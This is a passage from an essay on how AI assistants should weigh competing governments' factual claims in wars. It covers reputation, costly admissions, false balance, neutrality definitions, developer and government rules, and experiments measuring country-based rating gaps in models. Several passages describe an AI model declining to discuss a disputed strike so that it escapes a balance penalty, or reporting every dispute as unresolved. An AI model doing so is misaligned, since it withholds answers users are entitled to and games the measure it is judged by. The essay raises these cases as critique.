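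If no standard is privileged, we need another way to tell good norms from bad ones. Loi adapts a test from the moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who held that a principle is unacceptable if someone living under it could reasonably reject it, given the burdens it puts on them. In Loi's version, a belief-forming policy passes if nobody who shares the goal of a "robust, cooperative, self-correcting epistemic environment" could reasonably reject it.

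The test gives plausible verdicts on the clinic. People in B could reject adopting A's standards, because no evidence of theirs could establish a strike by A. People in A could reject it too, because it would keep them misinformed about their own army. Equal credence fails users who need to know what probably happened. B's ministry might complain that symmetric scepticism gives its accusations less weight than A's, but that complaint is weaker because the ministry can earn more weight by making fewer false accusations.

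Loi derives eight principles from the test. The table sets each beside a hypothetical answer about the clinic that would break it.

| Principle | What it asks of a model | An answer that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Lay out reasons, evidence and judgements about sources so that others can examine them | A bare "B probably did it" |
| Costly signal crediting | Give a statement extra weight when its cost to the speaker is a reason to trust it | Treating B's admission like one of its routine denials |
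| Challenge-responsiveness | Meet objections with reasons | Repeating the verdict when a user questions A's photograph |
| Revisability | Change policy for good reasons, but not under social pressure alone | Switching to B's account because the user is angry |
| Calibration | Neither overstate confidence nor hedge more than the uncertainty warrants | Calling B's guilt certain on A's word |
| Provenance | Show whether a claim comes from training, inference, the conversation or a search | Passing off A's press release as background knowledge |
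| Representation fairness | Do not distort or leave out positions in a real disagreement | Omitting B's explanation about a stray interceptor |
| Gaming resistance | Keep judgements stable when only the framing changes | Blaming whichever side the question names |

Most of these would suit a Platonic constitution just as well. The distinctive one is costly signal crediting, and Loi adds four "orientations" to guide it. A model should work out what position the speaker would normally take, what the speaker would lose by departing from it, whether the material is inspectable, testimony or a mixture, and what the speaker is in a position to know. For instance, a surgeon at the clinic can describe the wounds with authority but has no special knowledge of who launched the missile. B's missile command knows whether it fired, but has strong reasons to hide it.

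When material mixes argument with factual claims, Loi wants the model to divide its assessment openly, judging the logic on its own and taking the source into account only for the factual premises. A careful reader would treat al-Ahli in roughly this way, examining the crater evidence directly but considering who reported the death toll.

Loi also insists on separate judgements of the quality of an argument, the credibility of its source and the plausibility that the source really made it. For example, a post under the name of a general in B might argue from the angle of the crater that B's own missile hit the clinic. If the post is a forgery, it is worthless as an admission, but its reasoning about the angle may still be right. A model that calls the argument weak because it suspects forgery has confused the post's authenticity with the argument's quality, and Loi found this confusion in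 some of the models' explanations of their ratings. The three judgements can affect one another, as when a premise rests only on the general's word, but then the model should state the connection.

### When an admission deserves credit

A distrusted side's admissions deserve great weight if it rarely makes false ones, as the arithmetic in the previous section shows. Loi sets three conditions for giving an admission this weight: the speaker must really have made it, it must do the speaker genuine harm that bears on their reliability, and the hearer must know enough about the circumstances to judge that harm. An admission meant to persuade can still deserve this weight, but it calls for care. Loi cites the psychologist Robert Cialdini's advice to concede a weakness before presenting a case's strengths, because audiences take the concession as a sign of honesty. A ministry can do the same by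 admitting a small fault to make people believe a larger claim.

The killing of 15 emergency workers near Rafah, in southern Gaza, is a test case for these conditions. Israeli troops fired on a convoy of ambulances, a fire truck and a UN car on 23 March 2025. The army first said the vehicles had approached suspiciously in the dark without lights. It also said its soldiers had killed nine militants travelling in Red Crescent vehicles, according to Firstpost's *Israeli military changes narrative on killing of 15 Gaza paramedics*. An aid team then found a dead paramedic's phone. BBC's *Israel changes account of Gaza medic killings after video showed deadly attack* reports that footage on the phone showed the vehicles with their lights on, and that the army conceded its account had been wrong. The army attributed the error to the soldiers involved.

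That concession is weak evidence of candour, because the video had already settled the matter and denying it would have harmed the army more. The army's acknowledgement that the workers were unarmed probably deserves more credit, since the footage alone could not have established that. Neither concession supports the army's claim that at least six of the dead had links to Hamas, for which it had offered no evidence at the time. Seventeen months later the military opened a criminal investigation, according to the Associated Press's *Israeli military launches criminal probes into killings of 5-year-old Hind Rajab, paramedics* (2026). It still counted six of the 15 dead as Hamas members, according to Ben Kimon and Crissy (2026) on the Israeli news site Ynet.

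### Does judging in context let bias back in?

Loi leaves so much to context because no list of rules could cover every situation. A left-wing group that argues for a right-wing position may suffer different consequences from a right-wing group that does the reverse, so giving every surprising statement the same extra credibility would be wrong for at least one of them. Loi accepts that two models following the same norms may therefore reach different conclusions.

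This makes it easy for a biased model to favour one side. The model can call an admission of error candour when it comes from A and a tactic when it comes from B. Either description might be correct in a given case, so nobody could detect the bias from a single answer. As safeguards, Loi requires the model to base its view of a speaker's expected position on documented commitments, records and public statements, and to show its reasoning. But a model can write a plausible reason for a verdict it reached some other way. Loi acknowledges that nobody can assume such explanations match the computation behind a rating, and leaves turning the principles into auditable standards to future work.

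The test of reasonable rejection also has a gap, because it counts only objections from people who share the goal of healthy inquiry. A model that already regards B's officials as propagandists could decide that they do not share this goal and disregard their objections to its policy. The obvious fix is to ask whether anyone affected could object, including B's citizens, its doctors and a user with no stake in the war, since a policy that treats B unfairly burdens all of them. This seems to be in the spirit of Scanlon's view, but the rule has to state it explicitly.

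Checked records also reduce the need for discretion. If investigators know how often a government's admissions have proved false, that rate already reflects much of the harm its admissions do to it, so the model need not guess at motives. Where no such record exists, developers can at least fix the questions in advance: did the speaker say this, how would the speaker know, what would the speaker lose if it were true, and who else has checked? The model would answer these from context but would not choose which questions to ask about whom. This borrows from the Platonic approach. Loi allows that a sophisticated Platonic constitution could contain rules about expertise and admissions, so the disagreement is partly about how much a developer can usefully write down beforehand. For disputes between governments, where it is very tempting to excuse a favoured side, it makes sense to write down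 more than Loi suggests.

### What should carry a reputation?

Someone who judged whole sides by reputation would have learned from al-Ahli to distrust "Gaza" and from Rafah to distrust "Israel", and neither lesson would have helped much in judging the next claim. Gaza's health ministry, for example, had a reasonably good record on death tolls in earlier wars. DeBre compares its totals with those the United Nations later compiled from its own research into medical records. The ministry's were 2 to 4 per cent higher: 1,440 against 1,385 for the war that began in 2008, 2,310 against 2,251 for 2014, and 260 against 256 for 2021. Israel's foreign ministry counted 2,125 Palestinian dead in 2014, which is also fairly close.

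In the war that began in 2023, the ministry's total seems to have been too low. Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,000 households between 30 December 2024 and 5 January 2025 for *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict*. They estimated more than 75,000 violent deaths in the first 15 months, against the 49,000 that health officials had announced (Ayyub, 2026). In January 2026, Israeli media quoted officials who accepted a toll of about 70,000 for the whole war, though an army spokesman responded that the published details did not reflect official data (Camino Gonzalez, 2026, *Israel broadly accepts Gaza ministry death toll*). Someone who had rejected the ministry's totals because Hamas ran the government would have been wrong for more than two years.

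The same ministry's claims about who killed the dead deserve almost no weight. It describes all of them as victims of "Israeli aggression", and DeBre notes that it does not distinguish deaths caused by Israeli strikes from those caused by stray Palestinian rockets. If a source would blame Israel whatever had happened, its blame has a likelihood ratio of about 1. Most of the ministry's attributions may well be true, given how much of the bombardment was Israeli, but they don't help anyone identify the exceptions.

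Even "the ministry on numbers" is too broad a category. Its count for al-Ahli, issued within an hour, was probably much too high, while its cumulative totals proved accurate or too low. Associated Press' *Women and children of Gaza are killed less frequently* found that the ministry kept saying about two-thirds of the dead were women and children while their share was falling. In the survey by Spagat and colleagues, women, children and the elderly made up 56.2 per cent of violent deaths, which the researchers considered roughly in line with the ministry's reporting. The gap between the two-thirds figure and these findings suggests that the ministry's detailed data deserve more trust than its summary claims.

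Both governments made false claims around the start of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. On 24 February 2022, the first day of the invasion, President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that the Ukrainian border guards on Snake Island, in the Black Sea, had all died after refusing to surrender to a Russian warship. Russia's defence ministry said that the garrison had surrendered, and within days Ukraine's navy confirmed that the guards were alive in Russian captivity. Russia was right about the guards, but its officials had spent the preceding months denying that they planned to invade.

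These errors should not count in the same way. Kyiv had lost contact with the island, so its report may have been an honest mistake, made more attractive by its value to morale. The error is a good reason to doubt any army's early account of soldiers it can't reach, especially a heroic one. Moscow's denials were about its own plans, which its leaders knew. But Moscow would probably have issued them whether or not it planned to attack, so, like B's denial in the clinic case, they were weak evidence, and the troops on the border were better evidence.

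The cases support judging an institution by its record on one type of claim, made under similar conditions. But narrower categories contain fewer checked claims. Statisticians handle this by starting with the broader record and giving the narrower one more weight as cases accumulate. Suppose that 20 per cent of a ministry's checked claims of all kinds were false. An assistant could count that rate as ten cases of the type at hand, two of them false. If four of the ministry's five checked claims about the causes of explosions were also false, the estimate for its next such claim would be (2 + 4)/(10 + 5), or 40 per cent. With 40 false claims out of 50, it would be 42/60, or 70 per cent. For a new ministry with no checked claims, the starting rate could be the rate for ministries in general.

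Narrow categories also allow favouritism. An assistant that files A's false statements under "confusion in the first hours" and B's under "lying" will find that A's record on everything else is excellent. So whoever defines the categories should do it before looking at who made which errors, and use the same ones for both sides. The Israeli army's first account of Rafah and the health ministry's first count at al-Ahli would then belong in the same category, as early statements by an institution with a stake in the answer. They are still not equivalent, because the army could ask its own soldiers what they had seen, while the ministry was counting bodies during a bombardment.

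### Objections to distrusting a whole side

Judging people by their side's reputation can also wrong them. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker describes testimonial injustice, in which a hearer gives a speaker less credibility than they deserve because of prejudice about the kind of person they are. Loi worries that a model could rely on such stereotypes when it predicts what a group would normally say, and so reproduce the injustice. The Rafah killings may be an example. The same week the army changed its account, a surviving paramedic told the BBC that the ambulances' lights had been on. A model that discounted everything said by people in Gaza because Hamas governed the territory would have favored the army's story over a truthful eyewitness's.

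Fricker's concept concerns prejudice, and distrusting a ministry because of its checked record is not prejudice. Believing Russia's foreign ministry less about invasion plans after February 2022 does it no injustice. The objection does hold, however, against extending that distrust to everyone living in Russia. The ministry's record may have some bearing on what they say, because people in a dictatorship can be afraid to contradict officials. Human Rights Watch reports, for instance, that the authorities in Gaza detained two Palestinian journalists who were investigating rocket misfires in August 2022. But that fear is a reason to ask whether a particular witness could speak freely. If the witness could not, the statement is little evidence either for or against the claim.

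Distrust can also lead people to keep asking for more proof. Scott Alexander named this fault in Slate Star Codex's *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (2014). The essay imagines the philosopher Heraclitus, who held that nothing stays the same from one moment to the next, as a cattle rustler. He tells each rancher that the cow is no longer the one the rancher bought, then expects the bank to recognise him as the man who deposited the money. In a second example, a "Science Czar" rejects studies that favour a minimum wage, asking first for a stricter threshold of statistical significance, then for a randomised trial, then for proof that researchers haven't left contrary results unpublished. He then accepts a nonsignificant trend in six Ohio restaurants as proof that the minimum wage is harmful.

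Each of the Czar's requests is reasonable by itself, and the unfairness appears only when someone compares them with what he demands of the opposite conclusion. Alexander does not object to a critic who is that strict about everything. Human Rights Watch fits this description rather well on rocket misfires. After visiting the site and examining remnants of the munition, it attributed seven deaths in Jabalya, in northern Gaza, to a misfire in May 2021. It did not visit al-Ahli or examine remnants from there, and it left open who had fired. To show that its caution was not selective, one would also have to check how much evidence it requires before it blames Israel.

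One side may still have to produce more evidence than the other. In the previous section's example, A's accusation brought the odds to 4.5 to 1 and B's brought them to 1.5 to 1. Suppose an assistant states responsibility as fact only at a belief of 0.95, which is 19 to 1. A's accusation then needs outside evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4.2, and B's needs 12.7. B's evidence has to be three times as strong because of its record, although the threshold is the same for both. The demand becomes an isolated one if the assistant changes the threshold for B, or finds a new defect each time B meets its last request. The assistant can guard against both by stating beforehand what evidence would be enough from each side. When American officials looked for video of the deaths inside the Raqqa school, they set a condition that even a true report could not have met.

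The hardest objection is that the institutions and their supporters wrote much of the text from which a model learns whom to trust. If A's newspapers, think tanks and ministries supply most of what a model reads about the war, they will describe B's lies in detail and present A's as regrettable errors or omit them. The model may then rate A as more trustworthy and give even more weight to A's account of B. Suppose each side made 100 false claims, and the available text exposes 90 of B's and 40 of A's. A model that counts exposed falsehoods will rate B as more than twice as dishonest, and reading more of the same kind of text will increase its confidence in that rating.

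Like human readers, AI models can't check testimony without relying on other testimony. But some evidence does not depend on trusting the side that wrote most of the text. Some of it is open to inspection, like the crater at al-Ahli or the paramedic's phone footage. More comes from opponents who agree against their own interest. Israel's death toll for 2014 came close to that of a ministry it distrusts, and the Palestinian Authority, a rival of Hamas, told DeBre that it trusted the casualty figures from Gaza. A record of such agreements would be short, but neither side could have written it alone. A model could use it to test the rest of the text. If a newspaper regularly denied things that its own government later admitted, its judgments about the enemy deserve less weight too.

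The remaining bias comes from which claims can be checked. Israel barred foreign journalists from Gaza, and Gaza's authorities obstructed inquiries into misfires, so each has kept some of its possible errors out of the record. A free press exposes its own government's falsehoods, which makes that government look worse than a neighbour that jails its reporters. Circularity may therefore favour either side. An assistant can correct for part of this by using the share of checked claims that proved false instead of the number of known falsehoods, and by treating the record of a government that prevents checking as unknown. Such a government should not get credit for a clean record, but the missing cases don't prove that it lied.

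## Does even-handedness require giving both sides equal weight?

An assistant that has reached a belief about a dispute still has to decide what to write. In the clinic case, an independent company's satellite images raised the odds that B was responsible to 90 to 1. The assistant could describe A's account and B's in two paragraphs of equal length, attribute every claim, and add nothing else. Each sentence would be true, but a reader who took equal space to mean equal evidence would think the odds were about even.

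The assistant could instead take equal care over both accounts and still tell the reader what happened. It would present B's explanation, the stray interceptor, as well as B's own engineers could. It would then explain what the images should show if B were right, report that they show something else, and conclude that B almost certainly hit the clinic. It would give A's account the same scrutiny. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic, which makes Claude, says it aims for Claude to treat opposing political views with "equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis". An assistant can meet that aim and still find against one side, as a court does after hearing both parties.

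Some questions call for equal weight. Whether A should retaliate depends on how people value deterrence and the lives that would be lost, and no ministry's track record can settle that. Many questions have parts that call for different treatment. If a user asks whether the strike was a war crime, the assistant can be firm about who fired, less firm about what the crew knew, and open about how lawyers disagree over the standard. Equal weight is also right when the factual evidence is evenly balanced, as it was in the first days after the Minab school strike.

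### What false balance does to readers

False balance means presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence favours one. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff made the term familiar with *Balance as Bias* (2004), which analysed a sample of 636 articles on global warming published in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002. Of the coverage that dealt with the causes of warming, 53 per cent gave roughly equal attention to the views that humans contributed to it and that natural fluctuations explained it. Another 35 per cent reported both views but stressed the human contribution. The rest was split about evenly between articles that presented only the human contribution and articles that mainly doubted it. Over the same years, scientists grew steadily more confident in their assessments that humans were responsible.

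That study measured what newspapers printed. Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke (2013) tested how balance affects readers by randomly assigning 327 people to read one of four articles. One gave claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism, one gave only the claims for it, one gave only the claims against it, and one was about something else. Readers of the balanced article were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism, and more likely to think that medical experts were divided. They seemed to be less certain because they took the presence of two sides as a sign that experts disagreed.

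Telling people how many experts hold each view does not fully solve the problem. Derek Koehler (2016) told participants how many economists on a panel agreed and disagreed with various claims. Participants who also read a comment from one economist on each side distinguished less sharply between claims that nearly all the economists accepted and claims that divided them. But in experiments on climate change, Megan Imundo and David Rapp (2022) found that a plain statement about the weight of the evidence reduced the effect of a balanced debate. For an assistant, this suggests writing "the images strongly favour A's account" instead of listing the evidence and leaving the reader to weigh it.

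These experiments used subjects on which a large body of experts had reached a view independently of the people arguing. Such a body rarely exists in the first weeks of a war. Anyone who accuses a report of false balance also needs some way to know that the evidence is lopsided. A model that trusts A too much will mistake a fair account of B's case for false balance and trim it. So the accusation needs support from checked claims or outside evidence, not just the model's own impression of which side is more credible.

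Rules that demand balance can also lead people to avoid a subject. The American Fairness Doctrine of 1949 required licensed broadcasters to cover controversial issues and to present contrasting views. *AI's Political Architecture* reports a widespread belief that the doctrine led many stations to avoid controversial subjects altogether. A developer whose model loses marks for unbalanced answers can just as easily avoid the penalty by having the model decline to discuss the clinic, because a refusal favours no one.

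### Due weight, and who compiles the list

Wikipedia's due weight policy requires editors to represent every significant view published by reliable sources in proportion to its prominence in those sources. Editors should be able to support a majority view easily from standard reference works and to name prominent adherents of a significant minority view. A view held by a tiny minority may not belong in a general article, which is why the article on the Earth does not weigh the arguments that it is flat.

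The weight each side gets then depends on which sources count as reliable. Wikipedia's editors keep a public list of outlets whose reliability they have often debated. The grades run from "generally reliable", through "no consensus" and "generally unreliable", to "deprecated", which discourages almost any use. Some grades depend on the subject. Editors rate Fox News as generally reliable on most topics but generally unreliable on politics and science. They distrust Xinhua, China's state news agency, on subjects where the Chinese government has a stake, but still cite it for the government's position. Grading by subject resembles the previous section's advice to judge an institution by its record on a particular type of claim.

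One objection is that a list of reliable sources only moves the dispute to the people who compile it. Editors of the English-language Wikipedia mostly read English-language news. If they trust A's newspapers more than B's, A's view will be prominent in the "reliable" sources, and the due-weight rule will require editors to give it more space. They can then follow the rule perfectly and still reproduce the list's slant.

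Moving the dispute to the sources has some value, though. An argument about whether a newspaper corrects its errors is easier to settle than one about who bombed a clinic, partly because people can have it before they know which side the answer will help. The list also links to the discussions behind each grade, and any editor can reopen one, whereas users cannot see or appeal the grades a language model has absorbed from its training text. But an appeal is useful only if a disfavoured outlet could win it. A fair list would specify what record would earn a higher grade, and would demote a friendly newspaper for the same faults as a hostile one. Compilers could also test their grades against claims that investigators later settled, to see whether they had rated outlets as reliable for being on their side.

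Due weight is also limited in fast-moving disputes because it is based on prominence. On the first day of a war, the most prominent account may come from the ministry that held the first press conference.

### Neutrality as equal approval

Another approach is to ask people on each side whether an answer treats them fairly. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) proposes that on a controversial topic an assistant should by default give the answer with "maximum equal approval", meaning that as many people as possible on each side say it fairly includes their perspective, and that the share who say so is the same on both sides. Stray presents this as a way to quantify Wikipedia's neutrality policy. However, that policy's due-weight rule gives a minority view less space, while equal approval counts the minority's satisfaction as much as the majority's.

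*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines neutrality formally, using each side's average approval of an answer on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer is on the *Pareto frontier* if no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest difference between the two sides' approval.

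Suppose a user asks whether A should retaliate for the clinic. An answer that argues for retaliation scores 0.75 with its supporters and 0.45 with its opponents, and an answer that argues against it scores the reverse. An answer that makes the best case for each side scores 0.68 with supporters and 0.66 with opponents. A refusal scores 0.30 with both, so it has no gap, but it is not on the frontier because both sides prefer the two-sided answer. Of the three remaining answers, the two-sided one has the smallest gap, so it is the neutral one.

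Stray and colleagues tested the definition on 20 divisive American policy issues, including abortion, gun control and immigration. They took 200 questions from Reddit posts, some calmly worded and some angry, and collected eight answers to each. Five models each gave a default answer. GPT 5.4 wrote the other three under different instructions. One answer argued for one side, another argued for the opposing side, and the third gave each side a short paragraph and closed by acknowledging reasonable disagreement. The 7,434 American participants stated their own positions and rated four answers each, without knowing which model had written them.

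The balanced answers scored 0.68 with people on the more conservative side of an issue and 0.69 with those on the more liberal side. One-sided answers scored about 0.75 with the people they agreed with and less than 0.5 with the others. The balanced answer came closest to maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues, and no other type of answer did so on more than three. So people who disagree about a policy can often agree that an answer about it is good, and on average they approve of a balanced answer only slightly less than one that takes their side. The difference was much larger on some issues. Conservatives' approval fell by 26 per cent on abortion when the answer gave both sides instead of theirs alone. One participant objected to a balanced answer on school vouchers, saying "There are not two sides of this coin".

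Stray considers and rejects a simpler definition, on which an assistant is neutral if it has no effect on anyone's opinions. He describes an experiment from early 2024 in which talking about politics with various language models moved people of all political leanings towards voting for Joe Biden, by up to two percentage points, although nobody had told the models to persuade. A developer could measure such shifts and train a model until they disappeared, but the training would penalise every change of mind, whatever its cause. If a true report about a candidate would lose that candidate votes, the model would learn to leave it out, argue against it or lie about it. In the clinic example, the assistant would have to hide the satellite images from anyone in B who had believed the official denial. A count of changed minds cannot show bias by itself, because whether a shift is objectionable depends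 on how it came about.

### When one side approves only of falsehoods

Stray and colleagues chose questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon, and avoided questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. The clinic case shows the problem with using approval as a standard for facts. Suppose that after the satellite images appear, people in A and B rate three answers. "B almost certainly hit the clinic" scores 0.80 in A and 0.20 in B. "A's interceptor hit the clinic" scores 0.10 in A and 0.80 in B. "Nobody knows who hit the clinic" scores 0.45 in A and 0.40 in B. All three are on the frontier, and the last has the smallest gap. Choosing the answer with the most equal approval would therefore mean choosing a statement that the evidence contradicts. A government could cause this by convincing its own citizens of a falsehood.

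Stray and colleagues anticipate the complaint that approval is not the same as truth. They suspect that most factual disputes are about which sources to believe and how to interpret what they report. As a hypothesis for future work, they also propose that people will object to misleading arguments from the other side, which should push the most acceptable answer away from whichever side misleads. This probably holds when both publics want accuracy and can recognise it. In the clinic example, though, people in A object to "nobody knows" because it is false, people in B object to the true answer because their government has told them otherwise, and the score counts both objections equally.

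Stray's flat Earth example is more helpful. An assistant need not argue both sides whenever someone asks about the planet's shape. But if the user believes the Earth is flat, Stray would have it include the best arguments for that view, in the hope that the user finds the arguments for a round Earth more convincing. The assistant should describe the user's position fairly but doesn't have to endorse it. The original survey question, whether an answer fairly includes the reader's view among others, allows the same distinction. A citizen of B could say yes and still reject the conclusion. The main results of the 2026 study use a different statement, "I approve of this AI response", which makes it harder to separate fairness from agreement. When a balanced answer replaced a one-sided one, average agreement that the answer was fair fell by 2 per cent at most, while approval fell by somewhat less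 than 10 per cent.

A workable repair is for the assistant to first rule out answers that misstate how strongly the evidence supports each account. From the rest, it would choose the answer whose wording, order and description of each side's case both publics find fairest. People in B might still give that answer a low score. Stray imagines that the best achievable answer to a question about Gaza might win only 20 per cent approval from each side, because strong partisans tend to see even careful coverage as hostile to them. When facts are in dispute, the assistant may have to accept scores that are unequal as well as low.

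Applying the definition to a war would also require someone to decide whom to survey. Stray and colleagues suggest including a position when enough people hold it, but citizens of a dictatorship may not feel free to state theirs. Stray also concedes that an adversary could make a position look more popular than it is by planting text in a model's training data. The study of Chinese state media described earlier found that state-scripted articles have already reached that data in large numbers. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) concludes that true neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable, and that developers should aim for approximations. It draws on the philosopher Joseph Raz's point that neutrality can be a matter of degree. That seems right for wording and emphasis, where one answer can be fairer than another even though none is perfect.

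### What developers have written

In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith describe the values that Anthropic trains its general-purpose models to have. They hope that people of every political leaning will "rightly" see Claude as fair and trustworthy on political subjects. Approval alone would not meet this standard, because an answer that pleased everyone by obscuring the facts would not deserve their trust. Claude should represent several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones where possible, and stay accurate and comprehensive on sensitive topics. Businesses that build products on Claude may change some of these defaults, within limits.

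The constitution therefore rules out false balance on settled facts, but it does not explain how to weigh factual claims from a side that Claude distrusts. Much depends on what "a lack of empirical consensus" means. If a government's denial is enough to break a consensus, any government can obtain a balanced answer by denying what it did. Looking for consensus among people who have examined the evidence and have no stake in the result would be more sensible, but early in a war there may be no such people. Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer judgement to fixed rules because rules fail to anticipate every situation. They also want people's trust in AI to depend on how reliable it is. The same principle could apply to an AI's trust in government ministries, although they do not apply it there.

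The 2025 editions of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, contained a section headed "Assume an objective point of view". Under it, the assistant should by default have no agenda of its own and should describe the significant views on a contested subject fairly. The section favours views supported by reliable sources on matters of fact, and views held by large parts of the relevant population on matters of opinion. The assistant should give each view attention in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how well the evidence supports it. This is close to Wikipedia's due weight, and comes nearer than Anthropic's text to a rule about sources. But it leaves "reliable" undefined, and acceptance and evidence can favour opposing views, as they do in B after the satellite images appear.

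*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the objective point of view among the user-level rules, which OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lets users and developers explicitly override. For its own products, OpenAI commits to not letting localisation override anything above the lowest level, "except as it relates to legal compliance". So ChatGPT should not take a government's side merely because the user lives under that government, but a law could force it to. The *Model Spec* also ranks whose instructions the assistant must follow, and gives no authority to instructions in web pages or other retrieved text, such as a press release from B's ministry. The ranking does not address whether the assistant should believe the press release.

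On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a rewrite of the document around five values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, lists them as faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, facilitating human agency, and acting with care. Mowshowitz considers the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. A worked example would help with conflicting claims from two governments. The most specific source rule from a major developer may be xAI's 2025 instruction that Grok assume subjective viewpoints from the media are biased.

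### What governments have written

In July 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that sets two principles for the language models US federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", forbids manipulating answers in favour of ideological dogmas, and the order's main example of these is diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

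The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies carry out such orders, issued guidance in December 2025. Under it, agencies must write the two principles into contracts and obtain documents from suppliers, such as an acceptable use policy and a description of the model. Suppliers must also give users a way to report answers that break the principles. Neither the order nor the guidance explains how a model should weigh a distrusted government's claims, or what makes information reliable. The US government is also a party to many of these disputes. An agency that considered "the United States hit the school in Minab" a biased answer could complain to the supplier, and the order gives the supplier no independent standard to appeal to.

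China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid, among other things, content that incites subversion of state power, harms the country's image or undermines national unity. They also forbid false and harmful information and require providers to make their output more accurate and reliable. They contain no exception for true statements that harm the country's image.

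A 2024 technical standard also requires developers to sample a source before collecting training text from it, and to reject the source if more than 5 per cent of the sample is illegal or harmful. Harmful content includes material that violates core socialist values, so a newspaper could fail because of its political content, however accurate its reporting. On disputes that involve the Chinese state, this comes close to writing one side's standards into law. For a war between two other countries, the Chinese rules offer hardly more guidance than the American ones.

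### Should an assistant keep its verdict to itself?

Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to avoid volunteering political opinions, "in the same way that most professionals interacting with the public do". This reticence is most justified for people who serve both sides of a dispute. Judges, mediators and civil servants keep their politics to themselves, and an assistant that people of every party and country use seems to be in a similar position. If it announced which side it favoured, the other side would have reason to distrust everything else it wrote. It also answers many people, so a mistaken verdict from it does more damage than one person's mistaken opinion.

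The three roles handle facts differently. A judge keeps quiet about party politics but has to decide who did what, even when the government is a party to the case. Even for judges, the boundary is unclear. Verfassungsblog (2026) points out that neither Germany's constitution nor its law on the courts defines the neutrality judges are supposed to show. Civil servants serve ministers of any party, and their job includes telling those ministers what the evidence shows, even when it is unwelcome. An official who told a minister there were two views about an unemployment figure, just to avoid seeming partisan, would be failing at the job.

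Mediators do hold back from judging facts. An ombud at CERN, the European physics laboratory, describes telling a visitor that the ombud would not judge the facts she reported. The ombud might still help her assess whether those facts complied with the laboratory's code of conduct, but she alone would decide what to do. Stray quotes a mediator who prefers "multi-partial", meaning in favour of everyone equally, to "impartial", and who fears that taking a side would make the conflict worse. Restraint makes sense here because the parties have to reach a settlement themselves, and either can walk out. An assistant helping delegations from A and B to draft a ceasefire should show the same restraint. But most people who ask who hit the clinic are not negotiating, and they need an answer.

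An AI assistant is also less accountable than a judge. Integrity Institute's *Claude’s AI Constitution Series* objects that Claude gets a professional's discretion without the structures that justify it. Nobody can revoke its licence or make it face the consequences of a bad decision. A losing party can appeal against a judge's ruling and point to errors in the written reasons. This is a good argument against letting an assistant give verdicts without explanation, but a weaker one for silence, because withholding a well-supported conclusion is also a decision that affects people, and it is harder to notice. If the assistant shows its evidence, sources and degree of confidence, users at least have something to challenge.

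Declining to take a position can also favour one side. A government that carried out a strike often doesn't need the public to believe its denial, and may be content if people conclude that nobody can know. An assistant that reports every dispute as unresolved encourages that conclusion, which helps the government more as the evidence against it grows. An assistant that waited for the US government to accept blame for the Minab strike would have helped it in this way for months.

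The worst approach is selective reticence, in which an assistant states B's guilt plainly but calls accusations against A "contested" when the evidence is equally strong. Any one of these answers can pass as professional caution. Setting the same threshold of evidence for both sides beforehand guards against this, as it does against isolated demands for rigour. The assistant can then withhold its opinion on whether A should retaliate and still tell people in both countries, in the same words, who probably hit the clinic.

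## Do models judge the same text differently when a different country is behind it?

A single threshold for both sides is fair only if the model judges both sides' evidence the same way. Researchers have tested this by showing a model the same text several times and changing only the country it is attributed to. The difference between the ratings is the *source gap*. Any gap larger than the normal variation between a model's answers must come from the country's name.

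### One policy, four supporters

*Geopolitical alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) used two deliberately dull policies: a shared digital customs platform to help small firms with export paperwork, and a shared platform for public agencies to warn one another about ransomware and threats to infrastructure. Neither would change existing national rules or powers. A final sentence named the United States, the European Union, China or Russia as a supporter of the policy.

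Four models from 2025 rated each version from 0 (strong opposition) to 100 (strong support). Each model rated every combination of policy and supporter ten times, giving only a number. Chupilkin then repeated the experiment but also asked for a short justification, for a total of 640 ratings. The table shows scores averaged across both policies, first without a justification and then with one.

| Model | United States | European Union | China | Russia |
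|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.5 / 82.2 | 78.6 / 82.5 | 66.6 / 70.2 | 63.2 / 65.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.0 / 72.0 | 72.0 / 72.0 | 54.5 / 53.9 | 56.9 / 49.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0 / 85.0 | 83.0 / 81.2 | 49.9 / 69.2 | 36.2 / 52.2 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 85.2 / 74.8 | 83.5 / 74.5 | 84.8 / 61.5 | 81.0 / 47.8 |

When the models gave only a number, GPT-5 scored a policy 14 points lower when China supported it than when the United States did, and Gemini scored it 35 points lower. Both models scored it even lower when Russia supported it. Scores from DeepSeek, the only Chinese model of the four, showed no statistically significant difference between supporters.

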